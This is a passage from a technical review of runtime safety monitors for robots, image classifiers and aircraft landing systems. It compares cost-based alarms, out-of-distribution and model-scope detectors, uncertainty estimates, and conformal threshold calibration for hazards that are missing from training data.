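Some studies of robots, image classifiers and aircraft landing come closer than the stuck-connector experiment to comparing harmful and harmless novelties fairly. They either change the input without raising the danger, or score the same detector separately on recognising unfamiliar inputs and on catching mistakes.

### An alarm based on observed cost

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) built an alarm that uses only the costs a robot incurs in its surroundings, not how familiar they look. They define new environments as out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost is higher there than in training, so the alarm is not meant to detect harmless changes.

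Their training method gives the policy an upper limit on its expected cost in environments like the training ones:

$$\bar C = C_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{R}$$

Here $C_{\text{train}}$ is the average cost over the training environments, and $R$ is a penalty that shrinks as their number grows. The limit holds with a probability that the designer chooses, 99% in the experiments. The robot then tries $n$ new environments and records an average cost of $C_{\text{new}}$. If these were no more costly than the training environments, the probability of an average at least this high would be at most

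$$\exp\big(-2n\,\max(0,\;C_{\text{new}}-\bar C)^2\big)$$

The alarm goes off when this number falls below 5%.

In an experiment by Farid and colleagues, a robot arm learned to lift mugs, with a cost of 1 for each failure and a limit of 0.1. If the arm failed on five of ten new objects, the formula would give 0.04 and the alarm would go off. With four failures, it would give 0.17 and the alarm would stay off. When the researchers replaced the mugs with bowls, the alarm went off after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm.

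The researchers tested harmless novelty with a drone that had learned to fly between obstacles using depth images. They moved it to simulated scenes with four randomly placed obstacles, which differed from the training scenes but left the policy's expected cost almost unchanged (0.02 lower). One standard detector treats an input as unfamiliar if the network's top choice gets a low probability, and another does so if that choice gets a low raw score. They flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets, respectively, while the cost-based alarm flagged 0.1%.

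The researchers also tested harm without visible novelty by pointing a fan at a real drone. Wind doesn't show up in a depth image, so the policy can't see it, much as it can't see the weakness in the floor panel. The cost-based alarm went off at the fan's highest setting, about 5 metres per second, after ten flights. A detector that relies only on the policy's output could not have detected the wind.

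The alarm is less sensitive to small increases in danger. In simulation, it flagged fewer of the shifts that raised cost only slightly than the standard detectors did. On the real drone, ten flights through tighter gaps lowered the probability bound only to 0.19, which was not low enough to trigger the alarm.

A bigger drawback is that the delivery robot would have to incur the cost of driving through several acid puddles before it had enough evidence that they were harmful. A graded cost can help because it also penalises near misses. In the drone simulations, passing 250 millimetres from an obstacle without hitting it incurred a cost of 0.5. But acid does no damage until the tyres touch it, so there are no near misses to learn from.

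Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work. If those predictions came from a cost critic, the obvious source, the method could again miss hazards that were absent from training. The three-weight critic predicted a cost of zero for acid, so its average prediction over ten acid puddles would also be zero and wouldn't raise an alarm. The method is good at ignoring harmless changes because it uses direct measurements of harm, which a critic that wasn't trained on the hazard can't provide.

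### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two things a monitor might try to detect. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and out-of-model-scope if the model's answer is wrong. The second property depends on the model, so two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes.

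In one example, an image classifier correctly classifies 93.7% of ordinary test images and 80.4% of those with moderately increased brightness. A detector that flags every brightened image would detect the change perfectly, but it would reject about four correct answers for every wrong one.

A novelty detector can also miss errors on familiar inputs, which is more dangerous than flagging harmless unfamiliar ones. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, using the known origin of each image, in 54 combinations of test data and network. When the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the detector usually missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because those errors were on familiar images.

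The share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches depends on how common new images are. Suppose the classifier mislabels 6.3% of familiar images and every new one. If the two kinds are equally common, the detector catches 94% of the errors. With nine familiar images for every new one, it catches only 64%.

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors on both tasks and found that the rankings differed. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags inputs whose internal features fall outside the range found in training, caught the highest share of errors but did not stand out in the share of out-of-distribution images it caught. An engineer who picks a monitor by its out-of-distribution score may therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

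The new-class tests are flawed in the same way as UNISafe's first car test, because novelty and failure always coincide in both. A classifier cannot be right about a class it has no label for, but a cost critic can correctly predict a cost of zero for a mat it has never encountered. A wrong prediction is also not necessarily dangerous. If the critic predicts a high cost for the mat, the worst result is probably a detour.

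### Finding a runway in fog

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) scored both kinds of monitor on the same errors. The monitored network finds the runway in images taken as an aircraft comes in to land. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway, places its outline badly or reports a runway that isn't there.

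The out-of-distribution monitor measures four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, and flags values that were extreme in training. The model-scope monitor checks whether the network's internal features resemble those of correct detections. Dario and colleagues report their results as shares of all images. The table converts them to detection rates (the share of errors flagged) and false-alarm rates (the share of correct answers flagged).

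| Test images | Network wrong | Out-of-distribution monitor (detection / false alarms) | Model-scope monitor (detection / false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Mild noise | 32% | 100% / almost 100% | 12% / 17% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

All the images in a row have the same kind and degree of alteration, so comparing the row's two rates holds novelty roughly constant. The out-of-distribution monitor's two rates are almost equal in every row. It responds to fog and noise but hardly at all to whether the network is wrong.

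Mixing the rows would hide this. If half the test images are ordinary and half have strong noise, the same monitor has a detection rate of 84%, a false-alarm rate of 34% and a balanced accuracy of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy within each half is about 0.5. The combined figure is higher only because strong noise makes an image both unfamiliar and difficult. The tests of steering ensembles in snow and fog could have the same problem.

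The model-scope monitor does better on ordinary and foggy images, but it still misses most errors. On noisy images, it flags a larger share of correct answers than of wrong ones. Dario and colleagues recommend running both monitors with a third that checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the intended range. On ordinary images, the three together catch 48% of errors but also reject 39% of correct answers, which is a high false-alarm rate. More refined monitors might do better, and none of these uses an ensemble.

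Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that the members of an ensemble can agree on an input even though the network has failed to find the features it needs. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

One proposed detector looks for evidence that a network has found a runway. Its trust score starts low, and active internal features relevant to runways can only raise it. Using 34 of 512 features, it separated image crops that contained a runway from crops that did not with an AUROC of 0.96. The network had trained only on crops with a runway, so the other crops were both new and impossible to answer correctly. The detector might not react to a truck parked on an otherwise normal runway, because the runway's features would still be active.

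### Why better uncertainty estimates don't close the gap

Li and colleagues, whose classifier had confused dogs with cats, also explain that a classifier's uncertainty is about which label is correct, not whether the input is unfamiliar. A photograph with several objects in it may fit several labels, so a network can be unsure about it even if the training data contain many such photographs. In their tests, detectors based on the network's output distinguished these familiar but ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

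A network can also have low uncertainty on unfamiliar images. On one set of striped textures, uncertainty was about the same as on familiar images. Across 14 networks, Li and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar images would pass. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

Epistemic uncertainty excludes ambiguity, which is aleatoric, but Li and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that it can still fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited training data, a model becomes certain of its parameters and its epistemic uncertainty disappears, but unfamiliar inputs still exist. Li and colleagues found the same trend in a small experiment with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of an image classifier. As the training data grew, detection got worse and approached that of a network with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

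This seems to contradict the three-weight critic, whose uncertainty about acid stayed at 1 however often it hit crates. The difference is that acid had a feature of its own there. Suppose instead that an image encoder describes everything with two features, "crate-like" and "floor-like", and registers the puddle as (0.1, 0.9). With the same prior and noise as before, and $n$ drives over each of the two known things, the uncertainty about the puddle is

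$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2+0.9^2}{100n+1}}$$

This is 0.09 after one drive of each kind and 0.009 after a hundred. The critic then predicts a cost of about 0.1 for the puddle with very little uncertainty, even though it has no data on acid. So the thought experiment applies when new things are described by features that the training data already cover, which is probably common with learned encoders.

Detection improved only slowly as models grew larger. Li and colleagues repeated their test with a linear classifier trained on examples of the unfamiliar images. Even with features from their largest network, which had been pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on the hardest test set. The best real detector, which had no such examples to learn from, scored lower.

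Training the network with examples of unfamiliar images helped it recognise only similar ones. One network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unfamiliar examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice. A critic that has learned to avoid crates may have similar trouble with hazards that don't resemble crates.

But Li and colleagues judge uncertainty by how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, which a safety alarm doesn't have to do. If a critic correctly predicts, with low uncertainty, that an unfamiliar mat is harmless, it should not raise an alarm. Their result is a problem for cost critics when the prediction is wrong and the uncertainty is still low, as with the puddle above.

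### What remains after matching for distance

Wizgall and colleagues studied wines rather than hazards, but they used matching close to what a test of the rival hypotheses needs. They trained their estimators on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. Red wines are on average so far from white ones that distance from the training data identifies them almost perfectly. The researchers then repeated the test with red and white wines matched for that distance.

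| Detector | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, matched wines |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training data | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Ensemble of neural networks | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Classifier trained on both kinds | 0.997 | 0.954 |

Most of the apparent skill disappeared. The last row shows that a classifier trained on examples of both kinds of wine could still easily tell the matched wines apart, so the measurements contained the necessary information, but the uncertainty estimates mostly didn't reflect it.

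The ensemble also rose from sixth place to first in the ranking of methods, while two methods that had tracked the correct uncertainty best in the main benchmark scored 0.547 and 0.534. A high score on an out-of-distribution test is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well.

The ensemble's AUROC of 0.666 also shows that a difference that remains after one kind of matching can come from another kind of novelty instead of harm. Red wine was not a hazard in this test, but the matched red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements that the distance measure had not captured, and the networks disagreed more about them. If the red wines had been hazards and the white ones harmless, the same AUROC would have looked like modest support for the harm hypothesis.

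### Disagreement about actions

Reinforcement learning adds another complication because an ensemble can disagree about different things. UARL, a 2025 system, uses an ensemble of critics to detect environments that have shifted from the training ones. A shifted environment is not necessarily dangerous. Heavier doors and acid on the floor would both count as shifts in a warehouse, so detecting a shift is not enough to decide whether the robot should stop.

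In a gridworld study in the CEUR workshop proceedings, ensemble disagreement also rose where several actions were equally safe. For example, if the delivery robot comes to a pillar in the middle of a wide corridor, three of five policies might go left and two right. They disagree about as much as five policies with two options can, but both routes are safe.

Five cost critics may all predict zero cost for going left and for going right, in which case the standard deviation of their predictions is zero for both actions. An alarm for harm should therefore use disagreement about the cost of the proposed action, not about which action is best. This removes one source of false alarms, but it doesn't help with the mat, because the critics may disagree about its cost.

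### The missing experiment for cost critics

A proper test of cost critics would withhold one type of hazard, such as acid, from training. It would then include the acid, a harmless object matched to it for novelty, ordinary floor, and a harmful change that the sensors don't register, such as the weakened panel. The rival hypotheses make the following predictions about the critic's uncertainty:

| Comparison | Harm hypothesis | Novelty hypothesis |
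|---|---|---|
| Acid and ordinary floor | higher for acid | higher for acid |
| Acid and matched mat | higher for acid | about equal |
| Weakened panel and ordinary floor | equal | equal |

Only the second row separates novelty from harm. Uncertainty could also be higher for the mat than for the acid, which would be stronger evidence against the harm hypothesis than a tie. The last row only checks for leaks.

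Acid should be absent from the critic's training data, from the data used to choose its settings and, if possible, from the images used to pretrain its encoder. During the test, the simulator should record the true cost of driving over each object, but the critic must not be trained on these costs, or acid will become a known hazard after the first accident. The robot should approach every object from the same position and at the same speed, and the critic should evaluate the same action each time. Otherwise a difference in uncertainty may come from the approach rather than the object.

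The wine experiment suggests how to check the matching. A detector that uses only distance from the training data should have an AUROC near 0.5 on the acid-mat pairs under several distance measures, including distance in the critic's own features. The next step should be to train a classifier on the critic's features, using labelled examples of acid and mats. If the classifier can't separate them, the encoder has discarded the difference.

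Choosing the objects is harder, and could decide the result. A designer who draws a puddle with crate-like edges makes the harm hypothesis more likely to succeed. Tossing a coin to decide which object in each pair is harmful would avoid this bias, but the harm hypothesis depends on real hazards having something in common, so random labels couldn't test it. Any critic would have an expected AUROC of 0.5, as in the example of the two identical-looking buildings. It would be better to take the hazards from accident records and the harmless objects from the same workplaces. The coin-toss version is still worth running as a check for leaks.

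The test needs many different pairs of harmful and harmless objects. A thousand images of acid and a mat are still one pair, and the result may depend on some accident of how those two look. If the harmful object truly gets the higher uncertainty in 65% of pairs, an experiment would need about 85 different pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level. That is a lot of hazards to simulate, but each can be used to test many critics.

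As with dropout, uncertainty may just follow the predicted cost, so the experiment should also check whether uncertainty still separates the pairs when the objects have similar predicted costs.

Finally, a positive result would need to be checked with a second set of critics, trained on the same images with different costs. In the first set, crates incur a cost and cardboard boxes on the floor do not, and the second set reverses this. If acid has the higher uncertainty in both sets, something about its appearance is probably responsible. If it has the higher uncertainty only when the training hazards resemble it, the uncertainty depends on what the critic has learned about harm.

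## Setting an alarm threshold without examples of the hazard

Using an uncertainty score as an alarm requires choosing the level that triggers it. Shithil and Liu chose SEVI's thresholds using recordings of both failed and successful runs. An engineer preparing for an unmodeled hazard has no recordings of the failures it would cause, and may have to choose a threshold based only on how high uncertainty gets in familiar data when nothing is wrong.

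### Calibration on familiar data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold that limits the false-alarm rate. It requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to come in any order. Steps within a drive don't meet this condition, because each depends on the ones before it. Seo and colleagues therefore treat a whole trajectory as one example when they set UNISafe's threshold:

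1. Hold back $N$ trajectories from the world model's training data.
2. Compute the ensemble's uncertainty at every step of each trajectory. The trajectory's score is a level that at most a share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of its steps exceed.
3. Sort the $N$ scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the score at position $(1-\alpha_{\text{cal}})(N+1)$, rounded up.

Suppose the delivery robot has nine such drives of ten steps each, and the engineer sets $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ to 0.1 and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ to 0.2. One step in ten may exceed a drive's score, so the score is the drive's second-highest uncertainty. If the sorted scores are 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.18, 0.21, 0.26 and 0.40, the formula gives position 8, so the threshold is 0.26.

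Now the robot makes a tenth drive in the same warehouse. This drive's score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores, and it exceeds 0.26 only if it ranks ninth or tenth. So there is an 80% chance that at most one of the drive's ten steps has an uncertainty above 0.26.

Scoring each drive by its highest uncertainty would cover every step, but Seo and colleagues found that this tends to set the threshold too high, largely because the uncertainty estimates are noisy. The filter then classifies unfamiliar steps as familiar.

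They calibrated on 500 trajectories for the car and 100 for the simulated blocks, with both settings at 0.05. For Jenga, they had only 30 trajectories and set both to 0.1. With so few, the threshold depends a good deal on which trajectories are sampled. About 4% of calibration sets of that size would give a threshold that more than 20% of familiar trajectories exceed, twice the intended share.

The settings also allow more false alarms than they seem to. With both settings at 0.05, up to 5% of familiar trajectories can exceed the threshold at any number of steps, and the rest can exceed it at up to 5% of their steps. On average, up to 9.75% of familiar steps can therefore exceed it. For Jenga, the limit is 19%.

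### What the guarantee leaves out

This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't cover the detection rate for new hazards. If the engineer replaced the uncertainty score with a random number, the calibration would limit false alarms just as well, and the alarm would go off equally often for acid, mats and ordinary floor. In the example above, an acid puddle with an uncertainty of 0.2 would never trigger the alarm.

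The limit on false alarms is also guaranteed only if new drives come from the same distribution as the calibration drives. Drives in another building come from a different distribution, so the guarantee doesn't hold where the robot is most likely to encounter something new. Even in familiar surroundings, the guarantee covers only the ensemble's uncertainty. Seo and colleagues point out that it doesn't extend to the whole filter, which also relies on an imperfectly trained critic.

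In the task where a car had to stay in a strip, the researchers tested the effect of a wrong threshold by moving it 0.3 in either direction and comparing the resulting critics with the true safe region.

| Threshold | Published true-positive / true-negative rate | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 0.85 / 0.96 | 96% | 15% |
| Calibrated | 0.93 / 0.95 | 95% | 7% |
| 0.3 higher | 0.98 / 0.43 | 43% | 2% |

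The last two columns convert the published rates, which count "safe" as the positive class.

Calibration clearly gave the best of the three thresholds. However, this was the task in which the unsafe states were almost exactly the ones missing from the data, so a threshold that separated familiar states from unfamiliar ones also worked well for detecting unsafe states. An engineer without examples of the hazard could estimate only the false-alarm rate, and the highest threshold looks best by that measure, even though it misses more than half of the unsafe states.

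### A monitor calibrated on successes

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested FAIL-Detect, a system that monitors robots that have learned a task by imitating successful demonstrations. They tested it in both familiar and changed conditions. Its training and calibration data contain no failures.

FAIL-Detect's score measures how much the robot's current situation differs from those in successful runs. The most consistent version uses a network trained to turn observations from successful runs into values that follow a standard normal distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to produce values further from zero, and the score is the sum of their squares.

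At each moment in the task, the threshold equals the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. Conformal calibration sets the margin so that a new successful run has at least a 95% chance of staying below the threshold from start to finish.

Xu and colleagues compared several scores on four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. The best score in each case averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Choosing the best score after the test makes these figures somewhat optimistic, but they are well above chance. A monitor can therefore detect some failures without any examples of failure.

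The alarm may go off only once the failure has begun. In one simulated task, the score jumped when the gripper dropped a square nut. Successful runs don't include dropped nuts, so even a pure novelty score should rise at that point. For the delivery robot, an alarm that goes off once the tyres are in the acid would be too late.

Thresholds set from familiar runs gave mixed results when conditions changed. They still worked well in simulation, where the researchers raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through the task. On the real robots, the researchers changed the scene from the start, for example by crumpling the towel and putting a blue spatula beside it. There, the thresholds sometimes flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones.

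Xu and colleagues suggest that the robots moved slowly or jerkily in these scenes even when they succeeded, so some of these runs perhaps should have counted as failures. They recalibrated the alarm on successful runs in the changed scene, using 17 for the towel. This helped, but the robot has to complete those runs before it has a working alarm.

### Tuning on other hazards

An engineer who has no examples of the hazard might try to tune the threshold on other hazards. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested this on image classifiers. They combined three image collections, two networks and four monitoring methods to make 24 monitors, each of which had to reject images that its network mislabelled.

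The researchers tested each monitor against nine threats, one at a time. Three were sets of images from new classes, three were changes such as blur or brightness, and three were adversarial attacks, which alter an image to fool the network. For each threat, the researchers tuned the threshold in four ways, using familiar images alone or with examples of that threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. They then tested each threshold on separate familiar images and on images affected by that threat.

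To choose the best threshold in each tuning set, they used either the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, or the g-mean:

$$\text{g-mean} = \sqrt{\text{detection rate} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

A monitor that rejects everything has a g-mean of zero, but the F1 score penalizes this less. In 116 of 864 early trials, maximizing F1 produced a monitor that rejected every test image, so the researchers balanced the numbers of correct and incorrect predictions before using F1.

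Thresholds worked best when the tuning set contained familiar images and examples of the threat to be detected. If the set already contained the other eight threats, adding those examples made no significant difference, probably because the other threats outnumbered them. Without examples of the threat to be detected, familiar images alone worked better. Tuning on them with the g-mean gave higher g-mean test scores than tuning on the other threats with F1, and the F1 test scores did not differ significantly. These comparisons use rankings across 216 cases, so they don't show how much performance an engineer would lose.

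Dang and colleagues attribute the poor results from other threats to how varied those threats were. The networks still labelled some unusual-looking images correctly, while some attacks caused errors with changes too small to notice. The monitor's scores for correct and incorrect predictions therefore overlapped more. This suggests that if the delivery robot's alarm is tuned on oil spills, loose cables and broken glass, it might not work for acid. Tuning on a narrower set of hazards that resemble the expected one might work better, but the study didn't test this.

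The "familiar images alone" tuning set still gave the researchers many errors to learn from, because the networks mislabelled between 7% and 27% of its images. A company whose driving logs contain no accidents can't choose a threshold by weighing missed hazards against false alarms, but it can fix the false-alarm rate, as conformal calibration does. Dang and colleagues also tried such a rule, which accepts 95% of correct predictions in the tuning set. It caught fewer errors than the g-mean thresholds and had worse F1 and g-mean scores with all four tuning sets.

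### When hazards are rare

Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms if hazards are rare enough. Suppose that one state in 1,000 is hazardous, and that the alarm has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 states, 100 are hazardous and trigger 90 alarms. The other 99,900 trigger 4,995 alarms, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 4{,}995} \approx 1.8\%$$

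The alarm's balanced accuracy of 0.925 does not reflect this problem. In the crumpled-towel test, by contrast, the robot failed in 42% of runs, so an alarm with the same two rates would be right about 93% of the time.

For half of the alarms to be real in the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no drop in detection. Conformal calibration at that level requires at least about 1,100 exchangeable examples. The higher threshold needed to reach that rate would probably also miss more hazards, and familiar data can't be used to estimate how many.

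Whether a robot should act on such an alarm depends on how bad the response is compared with the accident it might prevent. In the earlier example, a detour made sense only if more than 5% of unfamiliar objects were hazards. At 1.8%, the robot would do better on average to ignore the alarm than to detour. Slowing down for a second look would still be worthwhile if it reliably prevented the accident and was less than about 1.8% as bad as the accident.

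### Responding to an alarm

Stopping is the simplest response, but it is only safe if standing still is safe. It is reasonable for a delivery robot that has not yet reached the puddle, but not for one already standing in acid, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

A fallback policy lets the robot keep moving, but this helps only if the policy can respond properly to the new hazard. If it was trained on the same data as the critic, its training may not have covered that hazard either. For example, a fallback trained only to avoid crates might steer round a crate and into the acid.

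UNISafe reduces this risk because its fallback also learns to avoid uncertain steps. This tends to keep the robot on familiar ground, which should help with the acid if the uncertainty there is high enough, but not with the weakened panel. When even the fallback's next step is too uncertain and the robot halts, Seo and colleagues recommend that it ask for human help.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, object that UNISafe can keep robots out of unfamiliar areas that are harmless. Their filter is ACoFi, which failed to prevent a collision in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. It adjusts its threshold while the robot works. After each step, it checks whether the critic overestimated safety by more than the current margin. With $e_t = 1$ if so and 0 otherwise, it updates the error rate it tolerates, $\alpha_t$:

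$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - e_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate and $\lambda$ sets the size of the adjustments. A lower $\alpha_t$ widens the margin, so the filter switches to the fallback sooner. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, and nine steps without an error restore it.

In the long run, the share of errors approaches the target even if conditions change, so this guarantee can hold in a new building. In two simulated environments, Huriot and colleagues report fewer safety violations than with a fixed threshold, especially in out-of-distribution conditions. But one drive into acid hardly changes a long-run average, and the filter becomes more cautious only after an error. As in the slippery zone, the filter also misses any danger that the critic's later estimates miss. Huriot and colleagues claim only that the fallback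 is the safest policy available according to the critic, not that it is safe.

Asking a person, as in the theory of agents with mentors, assumes that someone is available, answers in time and can recognise the hazard. A warehouse worker might identify the acid by its smell or a leaking drum nearby, but the weakened panel looks sound to people too. With about 55 false alarms for every real one, the worker may also start answering "carry on" without looking.

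The robot can also treat an alarm as a sign of a gap in its training data and gather more. Seo and colleagues suggest that future systems could improve the world model by using uncertainty to guide exploration. One drive over a mat would show that it is harmless and could prevent many later false alarms, but the robot can't safely learn about acid this way. It could instead photograph whatever triggered the alarm and wait for a person to label it. The engineer could also use any hazards labelled this way as examples when setting the next threshold.
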